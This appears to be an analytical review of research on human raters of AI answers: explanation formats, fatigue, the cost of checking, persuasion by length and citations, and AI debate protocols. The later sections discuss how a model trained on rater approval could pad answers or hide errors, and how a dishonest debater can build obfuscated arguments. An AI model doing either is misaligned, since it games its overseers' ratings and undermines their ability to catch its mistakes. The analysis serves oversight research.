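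Reading for longer did not make people much better at telling good AI advice from bad. The study presented the same information in three formats. Participants took 1.9 times as long with coloured highlights in the table as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written text. The text also raised, by a factor of about 6.5, the odds that participants would switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them, though this estimate is very uncertain (the 95% range is roughly 2 to 22).

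Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The inexperienced group spent extra time but was persuaded almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

### Stopping at an explanation

Explanations can also replace reading the evidence. Greta Warren and colleagues measured this in *Show me the evidence*, where each participant judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants saw an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group got nothing more, a second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain. The AI was wrong on half of the claims.

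| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

People who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave participants enough to make a judgment. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring whether people accept the first adequate reason.

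The click data isn't conclusive, because stopping early can be sensible. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents and said which one each point came from. For a claim that wind turbines never produce as much energy as it takes to build them, the explanation of the verdict quoted a line from the first document saying that a turbine on a good site could repay that energy in three years or less. A participant who opened that document to check the quotation could reasonably leave the second one closed. The click data would look the same if the participant had stopped because the explanation sounded right.

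Raters may stop reading because they have found one adequate reason or because they have checked the decisive evidence. Experimenters could separate the two by changing which document an explanation mentions first, or by sometimes putting the decisive evidence in the document it doesn't mention. Only raters who stop at the first adequate reason would then make more mistakes.

Other features of the experiment probably kept people reading. Both documents opened inside the page, whereas earlier studies linked to other websites and few people followed the links. In pilot sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. Participants concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a limit of five minutes per claim. Participants could choose "do more research"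 without any penalty or extra work, which may have made it easier for them to turn down wrong advice than it would be for a rater who has to give a verdict.

Participants who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often and the evidence less often. These correlations were small, and they don't show whether trust led people to read less or reading less preserved their trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

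If raters may stop at the explanation, its length and level of detail matter more. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Rhema Linder and colleagues on the level of detail in fact-checking explanations. They take it as evidence that highlighting influential words or giving similar examples does little to help people judge claims.

More detail takes more work. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes experiments in which people checked whether an output was consistent with an explanation. Any increase in the explanation's complexity made them slower and less satisfied with it.

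The way evidence is presented can reduce the effort of reading it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares short and detailed accounts of the data behind a property recommendation tool, shown either all at once or in steps. People who got all the detail at once reported a high mental load, which offset some of the benefit of the extra detail. People who got the same detail in steps wrote the best critiques of the tool, and their mental load was similar to that of people who read only a summary. The researchers scored the quality of critiques, not the accuracy of judgments, so the result may not carry over to raters. It does suggest that raters who find a long explanation tiring may need it arranged differently rather than shortened.

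### Decline over a session

Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, define a vigilance decrement as a fall in sensitivity or a rise in specificity with time on a task, and note that it appears in a variety of repetitive visual tasks. For a rater looking for errors in AI answers, sensitivity is the share of wrong answers caught and specificity is the share of right answers accepted. A rater with a vigilance decrement therefore reports fewer problems, whether real or mistaken.

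Average accuracy can rise while a tiring rater catches fewer errors, so a developer who watches only the average would think the rater was improving. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong, and that at the start of a session a rater catches 70% of the wrong answers and accepts 90% of the right ones. The rater's accuracy is 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 90, or 89%. Two hours later, the rater catches 50% of the wrong answers and accepts 92% of the right ones. Accuracy has risen to just under 90%, but the rater now misses 50% of the wrong answers instead of 30%.

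Evidence from labelling work suggests that fatigue affects labellers, but it doesn't isolate the effect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites crowdsourcing studies from 2008 and 2012 as showing that people perform worse with longer sessions and more repetition. It also describes a collection of social media posts in Nigerian languages, published in 2022, that people labelled for sentiment. Agreement between labellers fell from batch to batch in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and the collection's makers did not investigate why. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could labellers coming to interpret the instructions differently from one another, or harder posts in later batches.

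*FakeNewsLab* is better designed for this question in one respect, because it showed each participant the 20 stories in a random order, so late stories were on average no harder than early ones. Reading time for full articles fell sharply but accuracy slipped only slightly, and Ruffo and Semeraro consider the relationship between fatigue and scores unclear. Twenty stories is a short session compared with a working day, and the most tired participants may have quit.

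A fall in reading time is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because people also get faster with practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelling times drop over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. The researchers analysed this early phase separately. They also left out later tweets, partly because the data contained possible signs of tired workers. Practice can't be the whole explanation in *FakeNewsLab*, though, because people with full articles went from slower than the other groups to faster, and all the groups were getting the same practice.

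Faster reviews don't necessarily mean that a rater's attention is fading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviewers whose review time drops while their approval rate stays the same, or whose review time doesn't increase when the AI's work gets more complex. Both signs are easy to collect and worth noticing. But a rater who has learned the task would show the first sign too, and Spillner and colleagues' fastest participants were at least as accurate as their slowest.

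People may also check less because experience has taught them to trust the AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. One examined the AI's work at first but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said their attention had slipped without their noticing at the time. Rest would help a tired rater but do little for one who has decided that checking isn't worthwhile.

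Developers can measure such declines more directly by placing answers they know are wrong at random positions in a session and comparing how many a rater catches early and late. This tests whether raters catch mistakes, so it is better than a hidden instruction like the one Spillner and colleagues used, which shows only whether someone read the text. Developers would need to plant enough errors, since a rater who sees only ten in a session could catch four of the first five but only two of the last five by chance.

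## The cost of checking

A rater who skips an explanation may have sensibly decided that reading it would take more effort than it was worth. Some researchers think such decisions account for much of the mixed evidence on AI assistance. In their view, extra material helps when it makes an answer easier to check. Otherwise, people have little reason to use it, so they either ignore the AI or accept its answer without checking it.

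Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe a person given an AI's answer as choosing whether to engage with the task, by doing it alone or checking the answer, or to accept the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets the AI's mistakes through. An explanation affects this choice only if it makes engaging easier, and the researchers argue that in many earlier experiments it did not. In one, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Using that list to check the AI's answer meant guessing the calories in each ingredient and adding them up, which was about as much work as guessing for the whole meal.

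### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues put their account in words, but it fits a simple formula. A rater checks an answer when:

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals it) × (value of catching it) > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a check exposes 80% of its mistakes, and catching one is worth 50 cents to the rater. The expected benefit of a check is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 50, or 12 cents. If the rater's time is worth $14 an hour, reading passages for 2.5 minutes, as raters did in Si and colleagues' study, costs about 58 cents, while reading one highlighted quotation for 20 seconds costs about 8 cents. The rater should read the quotation and skip the passages, even if both contain the sentence that settles the claim. The passages would be worth reading only if catching a mistake were worth at least about $2.43.

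Checking is less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the benefit of checking falls to 2 cents, which pays for about five seconds of reading. Even the 20-second check would need a reward of almost $2 per mistake caught. A developer might pay that, but a rater on a fixed fee per task gains little or nothing by catching a mistake and loses money by taking longer.

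So a sensible rater will let some wrong answers through. Many researchers would count each of these as overreliance. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object that, by this definition, nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the correct answer is known. If a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, they argue, that is a good decision even when the AI turns out to be wrong. They would rather judge the strategy, by whether the person relies on whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

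In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check a chatbot's answer based on the likely consequences of a mistake. One said they were more likely to check if a wrong answer would matter more, if they knew less about the subject, or if the answer seemed illogical.

### Mazes with and without a path

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, whose difficulty they could vary without requiring special knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits, and sizes ranged from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Across five experiments with 731 people, the researchers measured how often participants accepted the wrong suggestions.

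In the first experiment, half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The highlighting made no difference on the small mazes, which people could easily solve on their own. On the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis it also raised accuracy. The researchers had predicted a reduction on the medium mazes too, but did not find one.

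In the second experiment, participants saw the same path written in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the highlighting, on both medium and large mazes. They did no better than people who saw only the suggested exit. The directions contained enough information to expose a mistake, but following them step by step was too much work. A small third experiment made mistakes obvious by turning the path blue wherever it continued beyond a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

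The fourth experiment varied the reward. Each of 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check never misses an error, then by the formula a check is worth 10 cents at the higher reward, or 30 seconds of work at the study's basic pay of $12 an hour. At the lower reward, it is worth less than one second of work. But many participants in the first three experiments used the highlighted path even though they got no bonus. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and people may also like to be right, so money is only part of what a check is worth to them.

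In the last experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for one that also had an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum to estimate how much each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. These amounts are tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on the medium mazes, but they fit the account.

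Mazes fit this account unusually well because anyone can see when a wrong path crosses a wall. Errors in explanations of factual claims are seldom so easy to see. The researchers acknowledge this limit, noting that they used "perfect" explanations that real AI systems do not provide.

The researchers had first tried a task closer to a rater's, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with the AI's answer highlighted. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. The effects seemed small, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the figures. Many participants had written that they skimmed the text or searched it for key words, so the researchers concluded that five paragraphs took little more effort than one. The amount of text is therefore a poor guide to how much effort checking takes. Someone looking for a date can scan five paragraphs quickly,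 but scanning helps less with the claims in Si and colleagues' study, which required a rater to combine at least two sentences.

### Which explanations allow a check

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They count it as a success when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They compare the useful cases to NP-complete problems in computer science, which may take enormous effort to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Similarly, finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but tracing a path that someone else has drawn is fast. On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer.

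Highlighting the evidence for an AI's answer can let a reader check the answer on one task but not on another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reader has to read the rest of the review to learn that it ends by calling the film terrible.

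Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which exit has the shortest route. Drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit barely helps, since the person still has to work out the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to all three would help. A rater faces the same problem with any claim that something is the largest, the first or the only one of its kind, because a quotation about one candidate gives no information about the others.

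If checking is quick and reliable, even a very inaccurate AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly 10% of the time, and a person who scores 80% alone but can tell at once whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's label when it is correct and otherwise works alone, scoring 10% + 0.9 × 80%, or 82%. The AI helps at any accuracy above zero, because the person loses nothing when it is wrong.

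Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five of them. In all five, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination clearly did not. In the remaining three it did, but people did as well without the explanation.

Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and it is easy to describe an explanation as checkable after learning that it helped people. Their argument would be stronger if someone had classified the explanations without seeing the results.

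They give two reasons why explanations that merely show what influenced the AI tend to fail. The AI may be wrong for a reason that sounds plausible, as with the film review. It may also be right for a bad reason, which can lead a person to reject a correct answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, no explanation could let a person check the answer, because it depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

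### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues' experiments are a good test of this argument because they used the same kinds of help on two very different tasks. Adding an AI explanation to the AI's answer made no detectable difference on visual puzzles. On questions from the law school test, it raised accuracy by 24 points, and students scored higher than the AI did alone. That experiment had no unaided group, so it is unclear whether the students also did better than they would have without the AI.

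Weak motivation is unlikely to explain the failure on the puzzles. In both experiments, participants earned 10 Israeli shekels (roughly $3) for each correct answer, and the AI was wrong on 40% of the problems. A check that caught 80% of its mistakes would have been worth about 96 cents per problem on average, the pay for four minutes of work at $14 an hour. Participants had good reason to check, so the more likely problem is that the explanations did not help them do it.

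The explanations for the puzzles were three or four lines of text about shapes. Participants had to match this text to the picture before they could test it. The explanations could also be unreliable, since the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes miscounted the shapes and the researchers had to give it the correct numbers. Participants who read the explanations found the right answer on only 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

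The logic questions and their explanations were both in words, which Cohen and colleagues suggest made the argument easier to follow. They also gave the two models different instructions, asking Claude to explain the best choice on each puzzle and ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about every answer option. With a case for each option to compare, students did not have to work out the alternatives alone. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the difference in instructions was the cause.

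The explanations by human experts accompanied the same questions but helped much less. Cohen and colleagues took them from an earlier experiment on logic questions led by Gagan Bansal, one of the 24 results where Fok and Weld saw no way to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also suspected that those explanations were too complicated to be much use. Whether a person can check an answer therefore seems to depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the type of question.

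### Two suggestions, or a set of smaller questions

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants could search the web. They earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per question.

The first was the AI's two most likely answers, which helped mainly where the AI was right. Across 122 test questions, seeing these answers raised individual participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Majority voting added almost seven points to the accuracy of unaided participants but almost nothing once participants had seen the suggestions (38.5%), as one would expect if the suggestions led different people to the same mistakes.

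The researchers then read the questions to see where the suggestions had helped, and concluded that the main factor was how much effort it took to check them. The suggestions led the majority to the right answer on 24 questions, ten of which were about long stories. A reader who had missed a detail could find it once they knew from a suggestion what to look for. On 18 questions, both suggestions were wrong but the majority was right, often because one suggestion was close to the truth and easy to correct.

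On another 15 questions, unaided participants were mostly right, but those who saw two wrong suggestions were mostly wrong. Some of these questions were tedious, and the researchers think people accepted a suggestion to avoid careful work they could have done. On 20 more, one of the suggestions was right, but most people still missed it. In the logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions among these 20, the correct answer was often listed second, and people seem to have settled on the first.

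For the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones on average and answered them. Participants had to answer the ones on which its confidence was below 80%, about one in five. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows how many questions each method got right, based on the majority vote of participants or of the combined answers.

| Type of question | No help | Two suggestions | Smaller questions | AI alone |
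|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (20) | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (16) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed reasoning (46) | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions (11) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spotting deception by an AI (17) | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All (122) | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

The numbers in each row are small, but the results for facts fit the idea that the effort of checking matters. These questions combined several facts, so participants could look up each uncertain one separately. The improvement on long stories has little to do with checking. GPT-5-mini was confident about nearly all of the smaller questions and passed almost none of them to people, so the method only matched the AI's score when working alone.

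On deception, splitting the question into smaller ones removed what participants were supposed to judge. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Each question was easy to check, but checking all of them would not have revealed the deception. The paper's introduction reports no change on deception, but its detailed results show that all 17 final answers were wrong.

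### What the rule leaves out

The formula uses the actual chance that the AI is wrong, but raters have to act on the chance they perceive. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This person would accept a wrong answer without checking it if it seemed correct and clear.

Warnings about an AI's uncertainty can help people decide which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could check an AI's answers through links or their own searches. When the display showed the AI's uncertainty about its answer as a whole, they checked wrong answers more than right ones. But in a version that marked uncertainty in more detail, one participant skipped the check because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information".

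The formula also leaves out the harm a check can do when the AI is right. A rater may misread a passage and reject a correct answer, as some of Si and colleagues' raters did. Suppose that in the earlier example, with the 12-cent benefit, checking leads the rater to reject one correct answer in ten, and each mistake costs 50 cents. The AI is right 70% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 50, or 3.5 cents. That reduces the benefit of the 20-second check to 8.5 cents, barely more than its cost.

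The hardest cases for the rule are raters who spend time checking and still believe the wrong explanation. In Si and colleagues' study, raters took another 1.7 minutes per claim when passages were added to an explanation, and the only benefit was that they caught 43% of the AI's mistakes instead of 35%. At $14 an hour, the extra time cost about 40 cents per claim. The AI was wrong on 22% of the claims, so each additional mistake caught cost more than $20. This estimate is very rough because each group had only 16 people.

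By the formula, these raters should not have read the passages unless catching a mistake was worth a great deal to them. They may have expected reading to reveal mistakes much more often than it did. The formula can describe the outcome as an 8% chance that checking reveals a mistake, instead of 80%, but it cannot explain why the chance was so low. A lack of financial incentive doesn't seem to explain it, since the bonus Jain and colleagues offered their raters did not remove the harm from explanations and verdicts.

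Experience may not correct a rater's expectations, because a rater who reads the evidence and still accepts a wrong answer gets no sign that the check failed. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem during training by telling participants after every practice maze whether they had been right.

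## Volume as a means of persuasion

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what raters saw and gained nothing from a favourable verdict. A model in training, as WebGPT was, produces the material raters see and is rewarded when they approve of it. If raters like answers with more material, training gives the model an incentive to add more, whether or not the additions help them judge.

Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that raters know how the evidence was selected. Suppose that any relevant web page favours a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each favourable page picked at random would support the claim by 4 to 1, so five would support it by 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that a model read 25 pages and cited five favourable ones. It would find at least five favourable pages 58% of the time if the claim were false, and almost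 always if it were true. The five citations therefore support the claim by only about 1.7 to 1. A rater who starts at even odds should end up 63% sure, but one who treats the citations as a random sample will be 99.9% sure.

The same five citations would be almost no evidence if the model had searched 50 pages to find them. A list of citations doesn't show how many pages the model read, so the rater can't adjust for the size of the search.

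### Amount as a sign of quality

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where people put questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and chose the answer they thought was better. The researchers then modelled how features of the answers related to the votes. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win.

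| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Length, on simple factual questions | 0.156 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim beside them | 0.285 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant |

The last three rows come from about 800 conversations in which an AI checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did. The researchers infer that the mere presence of citations may sway people.

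Irrelevant citations may have persuaded voters, but the correlation between those citations and votes has other possible explanations. Each citation in the analysis was paired with a claim, so an answer with more irrelevant citations also made more cited claims, and voters may have liked the extra content. Longer answers also have room for more citations. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one, since a vote records what the person who asked the question preferred.

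Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, randomly varied the citations in a chatbot's answers. Each of the 303 participants asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. For part of the group, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

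Random citations raised participants' trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This may be because each participant saw the same number of citations throughout, whereas voters in Search Arena compared two answers side by side and could see which had more. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and checking meant hovering over a citation marker to see the web address.

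The best evidence on length comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising attorneys compared pieces of legal work that the researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality. The attorneys preferred the better piece 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so they could have been responding to quality or to length.

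The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker piece to be longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again.

| Excellent piece against | Judgments | Preferred it when it was longer | Preferred it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate piece | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good piece | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

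A simple model separates the advantage of being better (Q) from the advantage of being longer (L), both in percentage points. In this model, the excellent piece won 50 + Q + L percent of the time before the rewrite and 50 + Q − L percent after it, which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. By this estimate, being longer raised the win rate almost twice as much as being better did, but both figures are uncertain, with 95% ranges of 5.7 to 20.5 for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q.

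Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias. A longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have changed more than the length. Also, attorneys in the original comparisons were no more likely to choose the better piece when it was much longer than when it was slightly longer, so they may have responded to which piece was longer rather than how much longer it was.

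Other measurements of the preference for longer answers vary widely. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses a set of human preferences in which the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges against human ones, reports that people rating relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. Replacing people with AI judges would not reliably reduce this preference. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, while two smaller models favoured them about 2 points less often.

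*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers of two older models, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers to a question. Many chose the objectively worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

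In conversations where an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. People may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, but the data fit other explanations too. Each claim might persuade a little, or a speaker who makes many claims might be more likely to make one that the listener cares about.

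### A seller with something to hide

A person can be impressed by ten citations without reading any, so none of this is evidence overload as defined earlier. Volume can also persuade by using up readers' attention, so that they miss the fact that would have changed their minds. *Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) analyzes when a seller would want this.

In her model, a buyer considers a product that may be good or bad. Suppose the buyer gains $100 if it is good and loses $300 if it is bad. Buying pays off on average if the chance of a good product exceeds 300 ÷ (100 + 300), or 75%. A buyer who puts the chance at 80% will buy unless she learns something more, and her average gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or $20. If she could find out which it was before buying, she would buy only good products and gain $80 on average. The seller would then lose one sale in five,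 so he would prefer that she didn't look.

Now suppose the law makes the seller disclose the one fact that would settle the question. He can still surround it with irrelevant facts, and the buyer has time to study only two. If she can't tell which matter and picks at random, she is certain to find the decisive one among two facts, but has a 20% chance among ten and a 2% chance among a hundred. Her average gain falls from $80 to $32 and then to about $21, almost what it was without the law. Persson proves more generally that as irrelevant messages become easier to send, the seller sends more of them and the buyer does worse. Persson also cites a finding that the ten largest American banks' disclosure statements for checking accounts had a median length of 111 pages.

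The incentive reverses if the buyer is inclined to say no. If she puts the chance at 60%, for example, the seller can gain only by changing her mind, so he draws attention to his best points and explains them clearly.

Raters who accept most answers by default resemble the buyer at 80%. If the model carries over, the incentive to bury a weakness would be strongest where raters already trust the AI. Requiring the AI to mention contrary evidence would then do little unless the rule also limited the amount of other material. But Persson assumes a seller who knows that further scrutiny threatens the sale and acts on that knowledge. Nobody has tested these predictions on raters.

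Overload can also arise without anyone intending it. In another version of the model, many sellers compete for one buyer's attention. As it gets cheaper to approach her, more sellers with poor products join in, until sorting through them isn't worth her while and she ends up knowing less, even though each seller is acting sensibly. Requiring simple formats may not solve the problem, because a seller can make the product itself more complicated, for example by splitting one price into many fees and discounts.

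### Arguments too large to check

Sometimes a misleading argument is so large that even an expert opponent can't find the flaw. This is a problem for AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to judge questions that are too hard for them. One AI defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, another picks a claim to attack, and the two continue until they reach a point small enough for a person to settle. In a dispute over a long computer program, for instance, the judge might only have to check which version of a software library is installed. (The debate version in Jain and colleagues' study had no such exchange.)

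In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could split an easy question into parts so that one part had to be false, but neither side could tell which. They called this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Two debaters argue about whether a very large number, the product of two secret primes, is itself prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, so the honest debater knows the right answer. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. At least one assertion is false, but finding it means factoring the number, and widely used encryption depends on that being hard. If each round splits the claim into ten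 parts and there are six rounds, an opponent who picks at random finds a single flaw one time in a million. Every step that the judge sees will probably look correct.

The judge in this case reads very little, so showing the judge less text would not help. The difficulty is the size of the whole argument. Unlike Persson's seller, the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the weak point is.

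An earlier protocol, from 2024, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the full argument in a form that people could check. An honest debater can then win without enormous computing power, but someone defending a program would have to document every part of it. This removes debate's main attraction, that nobody has to write out or read everything.

The 2025 protocol relieves the opponent of having to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the answer into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a claim to examine and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover earns:

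direction × (result − estimator's earlier probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The result is 1 or 0. In the last round, a human judgment determines it. In earlier rounds, it is drawn at random based on the estimator's probabilities for the next set of claims. The stakes rise each round so that an honest prover who catches a bad estimate late recovers any earlier losses.

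Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 points. If this happens again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. An obfuscated argument therefore gains the prover very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average gain small, with computing power not too far above the prover's.

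An honest prover is guaranteed to do well only under further assumptions:

- **Provability.** The prover must be able to answer correctly every claim that it breaks the argument into.
- **Stability.** Small changes in the probabilities of the claims must have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the statement that most studies find this survives unless a quarter of the favourable ones turn out to be flawed. A proof with ten steps, all of them necessary, is more fragile, because a mistake in any step undoes it.

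The protocol rejects a true answer if only fragile arguments support it. The authors regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell these arguments from false ones. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by how they had defined stability.

Other conditions apply to both honest and dishonest provers. The human judgments at the end must be correct, and the guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question. The bound on the estimator's computing power also grows at least eightfold with each claim added to a round, so the prover can split an argument into only a few parts at a time. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, with experiments on language models left to later work.

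### What training on such ratings would teach

*One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that earlier researchers have documented reward models' preference for longer answers. It tests for this preference with school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. The aim is that wordiness alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The paper also cites evidence that existing corrections often go too far and make the models worse. That would make sense if length is partly a sign of useful content, as Yang and colleagues suggest it may be for legal work.

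Models trained on these rewards would probably add citations and claims to their answers if the reward is large enough, though this is an inference. By Yang and colleagues' estimate, a model would gain more from writing a longer memo than a better one, and length is usually easier to produce. Even without any intention to mislead, the result could be material that wins approval and uses up the rater's time, as with Persson's competing sellers.

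The studies here provide no evidence that training has taught a model to hide a mistake among true but irrelevant material. Training could teach this only if answers with hidden mistakes got better ratings than equally long answers without mistakes, or than short answers that leave the mistake exposed. The second possibility is more worrying, because a model that is often wrong could get better ratings by padding every answer, without identifying its own errors.

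A developer could test for this by keeping a fixed set of answers whose correctness is known and having the model present them at several stages of training, with whatever evidence it has learned to add. If raters approve more wrong answers at later stages, the presentation is misleading them. Cutting the added material to a fixed length and collecting new ratings would then help show whether the amount was responsible.

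## What counter-evidence, added context and source ratings cost the rater

Cutting material protects a rater from padding, but not from a selection that is short, accurate and one-sided. Designers usually respond to that problem by adding counter-evidence, context or source ratings. Counter-evidence is evidence against the AI's verdict, and it should reveal when a study was picked from among many that disagree with it. Added context is the text around a quotation, which can show that a qualification was left out. A source rating labels how reliable the publisher is, to warn the rater about accurate quotations from people who are often wrong.

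Counter-evidence, added context and source ratings can't replace one another. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that later researchers failed to replicate. A rater would not learn of those failures from more of the study's text, and a high rating for the journal would make the study more convincing, so only counter-evidence would help.

### Counter-evidence

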